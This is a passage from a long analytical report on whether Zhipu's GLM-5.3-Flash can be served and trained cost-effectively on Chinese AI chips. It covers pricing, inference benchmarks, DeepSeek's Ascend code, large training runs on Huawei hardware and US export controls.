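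We can infer very little about hardware costs from these customer prices. Most of the fortyfold difference would probably remain if both companies used identical chips. Opus 4.8 is a different model, probably much more expensive to run, and Anthropic's price also has to pay for training, staff and profit. Zhipu can charge little for a while because its investors cover its losses, which were 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

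Comparing prices among hosts of the same model is more useful. Together charges the same as Zhipu for output tokens, and CoreWeave charges less. Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page lists the same prices as Zhipu for input ($0.15) and cached input ($0.03). If Chinese chips made tokens much cheaper, Zhipu would have room to undercut these companies, but it doesn't undercut them. The matching prices are consistent with equal costs, but also with higher costs that Zhipu accepts to win customers.

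Prices do help in estimating how busy the chips were. The anonymous test in August came to about 1,200 tokens a second per chip across 100,000 chips. At Zhipu's usual prices, with Doubleword's rate for cached text, that traffic would have earned about 21 US cents per chip per hour if 79 of every 80 tokens were input and 90 percent of the input came from the cache. That is less than the 25 cents assumed above for power and operation alone. With no cached text, the traffic would have earned about 67 cents.

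A fleet of 100,000 chips serving only that traffic would therefore probably have lost money, even at full price. So Zhipu's claim of cost parity most likely applies to a chip at full load. Unless other models kept the chips busy, Zhipu's actual cost per token during the test may have been much higher.

### What the accounts show

Zhipu's half-year results contain the only financial evidence for falling costs. According to 李, the company's inference cost per token fell by about 80 percent from the start of the year. Its API business, which sells access to the models, had a gross margin of 24.6 percent in the first half of 2026, up from −0.4 percent a year earlier. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Average API prices rose by about 101 percent from the start of the year.

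The margin is for the half-year that ended on 30 June, before Zhipu released this model. The results also cover all of the company's chips, apparently including some from Nvidia, so they don't compare Chinese hardware with Nvidia's.

Higher prices explain much of the improvement. With a margin of 24.6 percent, Zhipu spent about 75 yuan to earn 100, so it would have only broken even if it had charged a quarter less for the same tokens. An average price increase of about a third over the half-year is enough to account for the entire margin, and prices had doubled by late August.

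The figures also seem inconsistent. If a business breaks even, then doubles its prices and cuts its cost per token by 80 percent, its margin should be about 90 percent, but Zhipu's was 24.6 percent. Timing explains part of the gap, because the margin is a six-month average, while the price and cost changes run from January to the end of June or later. The API business may also have been losing a lot of money in January, or paying for computing capacity that its cost per token doesn't include.

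More caching could have produced much of the 80 percent fall without better hardware. If the share of input that came from the cache rose from 50 to 90 percent, the share the chips had to process would have fallen from 50 to 10 percent, cutting prefill work per token by 80 percent. Zhipu's token volume grew more than fortyfold over the period, and coding agents, whose input is repetitive, probably account for a good part of that growth. Better software and smaller models must also have helped, but Zhipu hasn't published a breakdown.

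On the September call, management went much further and gave a theoretical inference margin of up to 80 percent for the larger GLM-5.3, not for Flash. In management's example, 60 percent of the 100,000 petaflops is used to serve users, and revenue from it is 40 billion yuan a year if it runs at full load and every customer pays full price.

The figures are consistent with each other. An 80 percent margin on 40 billion yuan of annual revenue leaves 8 billion a year for costs. Sixty percent of the hardware costs 18 billion, or 4.5 billion a year over four years, which leaves 3.5 billion a year for power and operation.

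But this is a best case. If the chips are busy half the time and costs stay the same, the margin drops to 60 percent. If customers also pay half the list price on average, it drops to 20 percent, close to what the API business earned. Management's target for the end of 2026 is recurring revenue of $3 billion a year, about half of the 40 billion yuan.

### What a checkable test looks like

SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX tests show what Zhipu would have to publish. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the version for coding agents. The team recorded 393 of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then removed the content but kept the lengths and the pattern of repeated text. The test replays these sessions on each system with the original timing, first for a few simultaneous users and then for progressively more.

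The team publishes the settings and logs for every run, along with a check that the model still answers correctly. The check guards against tokens that are cheap only because of aggressive rounding. Most of the settings follow public recipes, so the results are close to what an ordinary customer would get. The results are curves of cost against speed per user, so readers can look up the cost at the speed they care about.

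The GLM-5.3 results show why the choice of software has to be public too, since a vendor that can choose the software and the measure can often determine which system wins. Nvidia's large lead at 150 tokens a second came from a test with SGLang on both sides. With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, the MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 racks over part of the range. That comparison used a measure that combines the wait for the first token with the speed afterwards, and SemiAnalysis cautions that this measure penalizes systems that accept a longer wait in exchange for faster text. Quilici and colleagues add that hardly any AI company uses ATOM in production.

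The comparison also depends on when each system was measured. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release in April. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days, from a version that barely worked. On Nvidia's B200, which worked well from the start, throughput for the same electricity still rose by about 1.7 times in six weeks. If Zhipu measured its Nvidia system before a gain like that and the Chinese chips after months of tuning, it could have wrongly concluded that the cost per token was equal.

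The test covers more than 1,000 Nvidia and AMD chips but no Chinese ones. Zhipu's GLM team is among the project's named supporters, so the company presumably knows how to get a system tested.

Public set-ups for Zhipu's models on Huawei chips don't match those for Nvidia chips. SGLang's *GLM-5.2* guide describes a benchmark on 32 cards from Huawei's A3 series, with prompts of 16,000 tokens, a limit of 50 milliseconds per output token and most weights stored in 4 bits. DaoCloud's B300 test of the same model, published by vLLM, set the limit at 20 milliseconds. The Nvidia system had to generate tokens two and a half times as fast, so comparing the two throughputs directly wouldn't be fair.

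### DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips

The best public evidence on what Chinese chips can do comes from DeepSeek, one of Zhipu's rivals. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program that serves its models, on 20 October. On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepInfer's licence lets anyone run and change it.

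DeepSeek published results from two hours of live traffic on the 950DT. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. That output speed is nearly three times that of Zhipu's ordinary service, though DeepSeek used a different model and probably a better chip. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) points out that these figures describe DeepSeek's own service, where most of the input was cached. DeepSeek also chose the two hours, so they may not be typical.

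DeepSeek also calculated that each card brought in about 117.9 yuan ($17.60) an hour at its off-peak prices. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) compared this with a rival's public benchmark that DeepSeek cites, and concluded that the 950DT earns about a third as much as a top Nvidia chip. The outlet had to infer the Nvidia model from a hardware requirement in the rival's code, and the benchmark didn't use DeepSeek's live traffic. But Cunningham's estimate in the summer was also a third.

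If the one-third estimate is right, the 950DT matches Nvidia's current chips on cost per token when it costs about a third as much per hour to own and run. DeepSeek described its costs on Ascend as among the best in the world, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), but it hasn't published what it pays for the cards. The 950DT may not need parity to be profitable. A busy card earning $17.60 an hour would make money even if it cost $2 or $3 an hour, several times the hourly cost needed for parity. Chinese companies could therefore do good business on chips that cost more per token than Nvidia's, as long as they keep them busy and prices don't fall too far.

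Outsiders can check DeepSeek's figures in a way they can't check Zhipu's, because DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Ascend, so a tester could serve the same model with the same program on both. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists V4.1 Flash at about $0.001 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $0.003 on AMD's MI355X, at 100 tokens a second per user. These costs are so low because nearly all the tokens are cached input. Anybody with access to enough 950DTs could run the same sessions and measure the cost on those chips.

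Zhipu's own model would be almost as easy to test. vLLM's recipe for GLM-5.3-Flash covers Huawei's 950PR and Nvidia's chips from the H100 generation onward, and its separate Ascend guide to the model gives the commands for two older types of Huawei server. Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of the model's speed or cost on any Chinese chip.

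## What serving a model shows about training one

Zhipu says only that Chinese chips served GLM-5.3-Flash. That doesn't show that the same chips could have trained it, because training demands more of the hardware in several ways. But modern training includes a lot of inference, and in 2026 several Chinese organizations reported training large models on Chinese chips.

### Why training is harder

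Training improves a model's parameters in many small steps. In each step, the chips process different pieces of text and predict each next token. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, which show how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. The chips combine their gradients, and a program called the optimizer uses them to update the parameters. Each chip needs the new values before it can start the next step.

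All this creates heavy traffic between chips. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of gradients for GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 640 gigabytes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's 910C. Before tuning, communication made up 52 percent of the time the chips spent running kernels. Serving also needs fast exchanges, but mostly within a small group of chips.

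Training also takes far more memory than serving. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. The Muon optimizer, which Zhipu used for GLM-5, keeps only one running average, so the total is about 12 bytes. For GLM-5.3-Flash that would be 3.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 30 Huawei 910Cs, while three can hold the model for serving.

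The chips also have to keep each layer's activations from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. According to *GLM-5*, Zhipu's technical report, the company moved these activations to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched them back when needed. It also split the gradients among chips so that no chip had to store a full set.

Breakdowns are another difference. If a chip runs for m hours on average before it fails, a job on n chips has a failure every

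time between failures = m ÷ n

The table uses the earlier example of one failure per chip in five years. It assumes the job saves its state every 20 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart after a failure.

| Chips working on one job | Time between failures | Share of time lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 228 days | under 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 0.8 percent |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 7 percent |
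| 50,000 | 53 minutes | 31 percent |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 52 percent |

If a service runs 100,000 chips in groups of eight, each failure makes only a few users resend their requests. A training job on all 100,000 chips would lose about half its time to failures. Saving progress more often, restarting faster and keeping spare servers ready would reduce the loss.

Intel's chips, like Nvidia's, can work together at the scale of the table's middle rows. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 220 billion parameters on Intel GPUs in the Aurora supercomputer. Going from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (parts of a chip) made training about 29 times as fast, close to the ideal 32. The team had to write its own training software, with extra features for tolerating faults. But the run covered only 100 billion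 tokens, a three-hundredth of what Zhipu used for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Small numerical errors are also more dangerous in training than in serving, where a rounding error can spoil one answer. In training, the error changes the parameters, and every later step builds on them.

Zhipu ran into a problem of this kind while training GLM-5 with reinforcement learning, a late stage in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. Some fast programs for picking the indexer's 2,048 tokens can pick different tokens when given the same input. That would hardly matter in a chat, but in training the model became drastically worse after only a few steps. Zhipu switched to a slightly slower program that always picks the same tokens for the same input.

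Training also needs more software, because most serving kernels have no backward-pass version. In the Shenzhen tests, the backward kernel for sparse attention took about as long as ordinary matrix multiplication. GLM-5.3-Flash uses sparse attention in 11 layers, so a chip could serve it well and still lack a fast kernel for training it.

### DeepSeek's trouble with R2

The best-known evidence that serving a model is easier than training one comes from DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Three people told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after the success of its R1 model in January. The company then ran into "persistent technical issues" and went back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay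 Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the main passages of the report.

Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Critics say Huawei's chips have poor stability, slow links between chips and inferior software, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). These weaknesses hurt training more than serving. The same article says the engineers had more success with inference.

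Many outlets ran the story, but it seems to rest on the Financial Times and its three anonymous sources. Some retellings also embellished details. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* refers to persistent hardware failures, but "technical issues" could just as well mean software problems.

Earlier, in June 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed an article in The Information that gave two other reasons for the delay: Nvidia's H20 chips were in short supply, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wasn't yet satisfied with R2. Both accounts could be true, so the failed training run may be only part of the reason R2 was late.

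DeepSeek kept working with Chinese chips. A week after the Financial Times story, it said that its V3.1 model used a number format suited to "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", Fortune (2025) reported. Its next big release was V4, which it previewed in April 2026, and there the accounts of the training conflict:

- Huawei said that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's.
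- Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself said it had used Ascend chips to train the model.
- An unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

DeepSeek's technical report says the company verified its method for spreading experts over many chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). But verifying a method is a much smaller job than a full training run. DeepSeek most likely used both kinds of chip, which would fit all of these accounts, but as Quartz (2026) points out, nobody outside the company knows how much of the work it ran on each.

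### Large models trained on Chinese chips

The R2 story is more than a year old, and Chinese organizations have reported several successes since. The closest parallel to GLM-5.3-Flash is Xing4.1-Preview, which the state-owned operator China Telecom released in early December 2026. It has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token, compared with 320 billion and 18 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that China Telecom trained it entirely on 8,192 Huawei 910Cs, including pre-training, the first and longest stage.

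Chi and Xu write for the state-run Global Times, cite other media for this claim and give no benchmark scores. But China Telecom also livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 cards for three days in late November. The livestream provides more evidence than a press release alone, though it can't show how good the model is.

A rough calculation suggests that 8,192 of these chips would be enough for GLM-5.3-Flash too. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass:

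6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Tuning took the Shenzhen team from 12 to 34 percent of the 910C's rated speed. At 34 percent, 8,192 chips would need about 17 days for training, and at 12 percent about seven weeks. The estimate leaves out attention and breakdowns, and a larger cluster may be less efficient than the Shenzhen one. China clearly has enough chips to train a model of this size, but the hard part is keeping thousands of them working together correctly for weeks.

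Chi and Xu give two more examples. The food-delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese cards. If all of them worked on one job, the assumptions above imply a failure about every hour, and coping with that would be impressive. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

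The Shenzhen project is better documented than any of these, but it was a smaller job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the team used at least 1,000 of the 910Cs. It started from DeepSeek's finished model and specialized it in operations research, which covers problems like scheduling and logistics. This kind of post-training needs the full memory for gradients and optimizer state, and the chips have to work in step, but it uses far less text than pre-training.

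*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that understands and generates images, which its developers trained and served only on Ascend. Part of the porting was easy because an adapter redirects commands meant for Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. But the developers had to rebuild the kernel for the model's experts, and the memory on each chip was the tightest limit during training. Zhipu reports the same limit for serving.

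These cases are strong evidence that Chinese chips can train large models. They are weaker evidence about cost, because none of these organizations has published what it spent on training or how much time it lost to failures.

### How inference chips can help with training

Supporters of Zhipu's case can also reply that serving and training are no longer separate jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. In the version that Zhipu describes for GLM-5's training on agent tasks, the weight given to attempt i is

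weight = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts at a coding task pass the tests and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The two good attempts then get a weight of 0.75 and the rest −0.25, so training makes the model more likely to write something like the good ones.

Generating the attempts is ordinary inference. It takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from the same token takes about six, so generation is about a quarter of the arithmetic. But generation uses chips less efficiently because they spend much of the time waiting for memory. If chips reach 5 percent of their rated speed during generation and 35 percent during learning, generation takes up about 70 percent of the chip time. The 5 and 35 percent figures are assumptions, and the true share varies a lot with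 the task and the batch size.

李 reports that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture, total size and number of active parameters as GLM-5.2. Zhipu credits the newer model's gains, including a rise of more than 50 percent in its completion rate on coding tasks, to much more reinforcement learning and a wider range of long tasks to practise on. Much of the work that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 was therefore probably inference.

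Zhipu's training software would make it fairly easy to give that work to a separate fleet. For GLM-5's agent training, Zhipu ran generation and learning on different chips. The generation side accepts requests through the same kind of interface as a normal service and, like Zhipu's public service, separates prefill from decode. If a server stops responding, the system removes it and sends its work to other servers.

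The two sides also don't need an especially fast connection, because the learning side sends new parameters only after a set number of updates. A 744-billion-parameter model at 8 bits is 744 gigabytes, which takes about a minute to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The generating chips could therefore be in another city. A service with 100,000 chips could use the many that are idle at night to generate attempts.

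The main obstacle is that different chips calculate slightly different results. GLM-5's training system compares the probability that each side gives to a token:

ρ = probability on the learning side ÷ probability on the generating side

For reasoning tasks, it ignores any token for which ρ is below ½ or above 2, because learning from such a token could push the model in the wrong direction. If the model learned on Nvidia's chips and generated tokens on Huawei's, more tokens would probably fall outside that range. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* explains that vLLM runs on Ascend through a plug-in that replaces large parts of the program, so the same model runs on different code. GLM-5's trouble with the indexer shows how sensitive this stage can be.

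There is no direct evidence that Zhipu uses its Chinese inference chips this way. The GLM-5 report doesn't name the chips on either side. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) says that Zhipu has models generate training data by playing against themselves, then has other models check it. That is also inference, but the article doesn't name the hardware. The strongest support for the idea is that it would make sense for a company so short of computing power this spring to use every chip it has.

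### The chips behind Zhipu's own models

Claims about how Zhipu trained its models range from official announcements to rumours.

| Model | Who says that Chinese chips trained it | What Zhipu has published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu and Huawei | An announcement that names the Huawei servers |
| GLM-5 | A post on Hugging Face, citing Reuters | A technical report that names no training chips |
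| GLM-5.2 | Press reports | No known document that says so |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody, as far as is known | Statements about serving only |

Only the claim about GLM-Image is solid. In January 2026 Zhipu and Huawei released this image generator and said that the entire process, from data preparation to training, had run on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training models. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) reported the announcement. GLM-Image is much smaller than Zhipu's main language models, so it doesn't show that the company could train those on the same hardware.

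Two pages credit Reuters with conflicting claims about GLM-5. The Hugging Face post *GLM-5* says Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore and no Nvidia hardware, but adds that the company hasn't confirmed this. Digital Applied's *GLM-5 Released* (2026) says Reuters reported the use of domestic chips only "for inference". The second account fits Zhipu's technical report better, because the report's chapter on Chinese chips is entirely about serving.

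Two details in the technical report also make the first version unlikely. Zhipu's program for choosing the 2,048 tokens comes from PyTorch, a rival of MindSpore, so at least the reinforcement learning didn't run on MindSpore alone. PyTorch also works on Huawei's chips, so its use doesn't show which hardware Zhipu had. But one of the programs that made the model collapse was written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Zhipu had to run some reinforcement learning with that program to see the collapse, very probably on Nvidia's chips. The company may have bought such chips before the US restrictions applied to it, or rented them abroad.

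The claim about GLM-5.2 also has a weak source. Hong, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, wrote in June that Zhipu said it had trained the model only on Ascend chips. The article relies on the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt and doesn't quote a Zhipu document. GLM-5.2 has the same total and active parameter counts as GLM-5, so Zhipu probably built it from the same base model. In that case, the claim can be true only if Zhipu also trained GLM-5's base model on Ascend.

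Zhipu seems to be preparing to train on Chinese chips at scale. Its new 1-gigawatt data centre is reportedly for developing the GLM models. ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026) links to a Bloomberg article about the data centre whose web address includes the words "to train AI". Zhipu also reportedly has clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, which would be slightly larger than the one China Telecom used. Zhipu said at the end of August that it was already training its next base model, but did not say where or on which chips.

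Zhipu also plans to spend about 60 percent of the $5 billion it raised in September on the next GLM model, a system for models to train themselves, and the computing power for both, according to 字母榜. In an example management gave to show how investing in a 100,000-petaflop fleet could pay off, 40 percent of the fleet was for training and research and the rest served users, 吕 reported. If those are 16-bit petaflops, the 40 percent equals about 50,000 Huawei 910Cs, as many cards as Meituan had. Management didn't say that Zhipu divides its own chips this way.

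So far Zhipu seems to have spent more on computing for research than for customers. In 2025, computing made up 70.7 percent of its research and development costs, according to *大模型公司造芯* (胡, 2026). If the share was the same in the first half of 2026, research computing cost about 1.5 billion yuan, over twice the company's entire cost of sales. Some of that money probably paid for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, so the total doesn't show how much hardware Zhipu needs for pre-training.

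A November blog post on 东方财富网, *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, claims that Zhipu has a separate team of more than 150 people working to train its next generation of models on Chinese chips, not just to produce demonstrations that run. The post cites unnamed people close to the project and repeats a rumour that Zhipu and DeepSeek each plan to train a 5-trillion-parameter model on Chinese hardware. It is a poor source, but if it is right about the team, Zhipu was still working out in November how to train its largest models on Chinese chips, which would be odd if it had already trained GLM-5 on them from start to finish.

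## What the claim means for self-sufficiency and US export controls

Services like Zhipu's are part of a debate over whether US export controls work. Some argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and that Chinese companies can now serve advanced models without Nvidia. Others argue that the controls still constrain China because they limit how much computing power it can build in total. Both sides can accept everything Zhipu said about GLM-5.3-Flash, since they disagree about how many chips China can make and how many it needs.

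### What the US restricted as of December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It first restricted advanced AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

BIS rates chips by their "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillion operations a second × bits per number

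Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has judged applications to sell chips of this class to China case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) limits this treatment to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for any chip that reaches either limit. Nvidia's Rubin has a TPP of about 140,000, nearly seven times the limit.

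The H200 licences require the exporter to show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and they cap shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips first. The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

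None of this helped Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. According to its *News and Updates* page, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally presumes that it will refuse licences for listed companies, though suppliers can always apply. Chinese buyers of H200s also have to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, so Zhipu shouldn't have been able to rent them from a Chinese cloud company either.

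Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China after sales of $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centres out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). BIS can still grant licences, but Nvidia isn't using them for now.

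**Rented computing.** A Chinese company can avoid importing chips by renting them in another country. BIS has been closing this route in steps, and in May 2026 it confirmed that the foreign branches of Chinese companies also need a licence for advanced chips. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but BIS had cast doubt on it in 2025 by suspending enforcement of a related rule.

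The bigger step came on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips serving such customers in a single data centre or a group networked to work as one.

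| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | about 86 |
| Huawei 910C (for comparison) | 12,800 | about 940 |

The limit is low for a company that serves millions of users. Just reading the prompts in the Ox Alpha test would have taken about 1,500 H200s, even with 90 percent of the text cached. The limit does leave room to train models of Flash's size. GLM-5.3-Flash took roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which 760 H200s running at 34 percent of their rated 16-bit speed could do in about five months. A model with ten times as many active parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would take about four years, so the rule leaves very little room for much larger models. A company might get around the rule by renting from several data centres that aren't linked.

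The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so much of this rented computing is probably still running in December 2026. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China.

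Nvidia had already begun, on its own, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) has required an export licence for high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. The rule affects Zhipu only indirectly, through companies like Huawei that need the memory to build AI chips.

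The controls on chipmaking machines keep the most advanced equipment out of Chinese factories. In August 2025 BIS extended them to foreign-owned chip factories in China, some of which had been able to import American machines without a licence. It said it would license what the factories need to keep running, but not what they need to expand or upgrade their technology. Some equipment has still got through. In February 2026 the American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines worth about half that through South Korea to a Chinese company on the US Entity List in 2021 and 2022.

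The November rule also makes it harder for a Chinese chip designer to use a foreign factory. Factories have to presume that an advanced chip is restricted, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show otherwise. If Zhipu goes ahead with its own chip, it will most likely have to get it made in China.

Subsidiaries of a company on the Entity List aren't currently listed automatically. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule to cover any company at least half owned by a listed one, then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. If BIS then lets the rule take effect, it would presumably cover XCore Sigma, the compiler company Zhipu bought in July.

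US policy changed direction within a year. In January the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling H200s to China would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". In November his bureau issued a rule that it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. The two readings of the controls evidently also have supporters inside the government.

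### What China does

China also restricts this trade. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres built with state money to use only domestic AI chips. Chinese officials had already encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips. After President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow H200 sales, David Sacks, his AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

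Mark (2026), in *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong*, reports that 600,000 H200s are stuck in Hong Kong while Beijing presses technology companies to buy domestic chips. He attributes the number to a Reuters exclusive of 5 November, but his post is on an investment blog, so it deserves some caution.

The number is also hard to fit with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion, over seven times the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported. The rest would have to be chips sold in earlier quarters, bought from other sellers, or not yet paid for. If the number is right, though, those H200s could on paper do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 740,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, nearly as many as all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

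China also plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on building data centres across the country over five years, according to the Bloomberg report that 凤凰网科技 relayed in July. Zhipu's management put the price of one 910C's capacity at about 240,000 yuan. At that price, half of the 2 trillion yuan would buy the equivalent of about 4.2 million 910Cs, or 830,000 a year.

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. Half of the plan's money could buy Huawei's entire output at that rate for five years, not counting any purchases by private companies. The report doesn't say how much of the money would go to chips, so half is a guess. But chip supply will probably run out well before the money does.

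### A protected market

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, has argued for years that the US shouldn't abandon the Chinese market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country". Huang had a financial interest in selling chips to China, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

A new chip is hard to sell even when the hardware is decent, because customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and don't want to rewrite it for something slower. In an open market, most Chinese AI companies would keep buying from Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers would have few customers to learn from.

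Export controls keep Chinese AI companies from buying their first choice of chips, so they have to buy domestic ones and write software for them. Their purchases fund the next generation of hardware, and the software makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Moore Threads increased its revenue by 147 percent in the first half of 2026, and Cambricon planned to more than triple its production this year.

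Zhipu is a good example for this side. Nineteen months after the US cut it off, it was serving a model on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 on Chinese chips, using software it had largely adapted itself. Now that DeepSeek has published its code for Huawei's chips, other companies don't have to start from nothing.

If this is right, bringing back Nvidia's chips wouldn't undo the change. Sacks's remark about the H200 also suggests this. The US had counted on Chinese companies wanting its second-best chips and staying dependent on them, but by his account Beijing recognized the strategy.

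One weakness in the argument is that Beijing also protects its chipmakers. If China would have kept Nvidia's chips out of state-funded data centres anyway, US controls can explain only part of the Chinese industry's growth. Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without them. Zhipu was buying more Chinese chips in March because demand had jumped, and the Entity List left it no legal alternative, so its case can't separate the effect of US controls from that of Beijing's protection.

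Turning chips away also doesn't prove that a country has enough of them. A government may accept a shortage for some years to build up an industry it considers vital. The 600,000 H200s, if they exist, would be as consistent with that explanation as with China no longer needing Nvidia.

### A limit on the total

The export controls could still constrain Chinese companies even if everything Zhipu said is true. If 100,000 Chinese chips did carry all the traffic, at the same cost per token as Nvidia's, that would tell us only about one service with one fairly small model. The controls are meant to limit the total computing power that Chinese companies can use for training, serving and research combined.

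Each set of controls limits that total at a different stage. Controls on the best chipmaking machines mean that Chinese factories make fewer and slower processor dies. Controls on foreign memory keep Chinese companies from turning all their dies into finished AI chips, and controls on renting chips abroad keep them from making up the shortfall that way.

BIS put this aim into words in its November rule, which says the restrictions will undermine the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. (It calls them "Super Intelligence" models, because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US government documents.)

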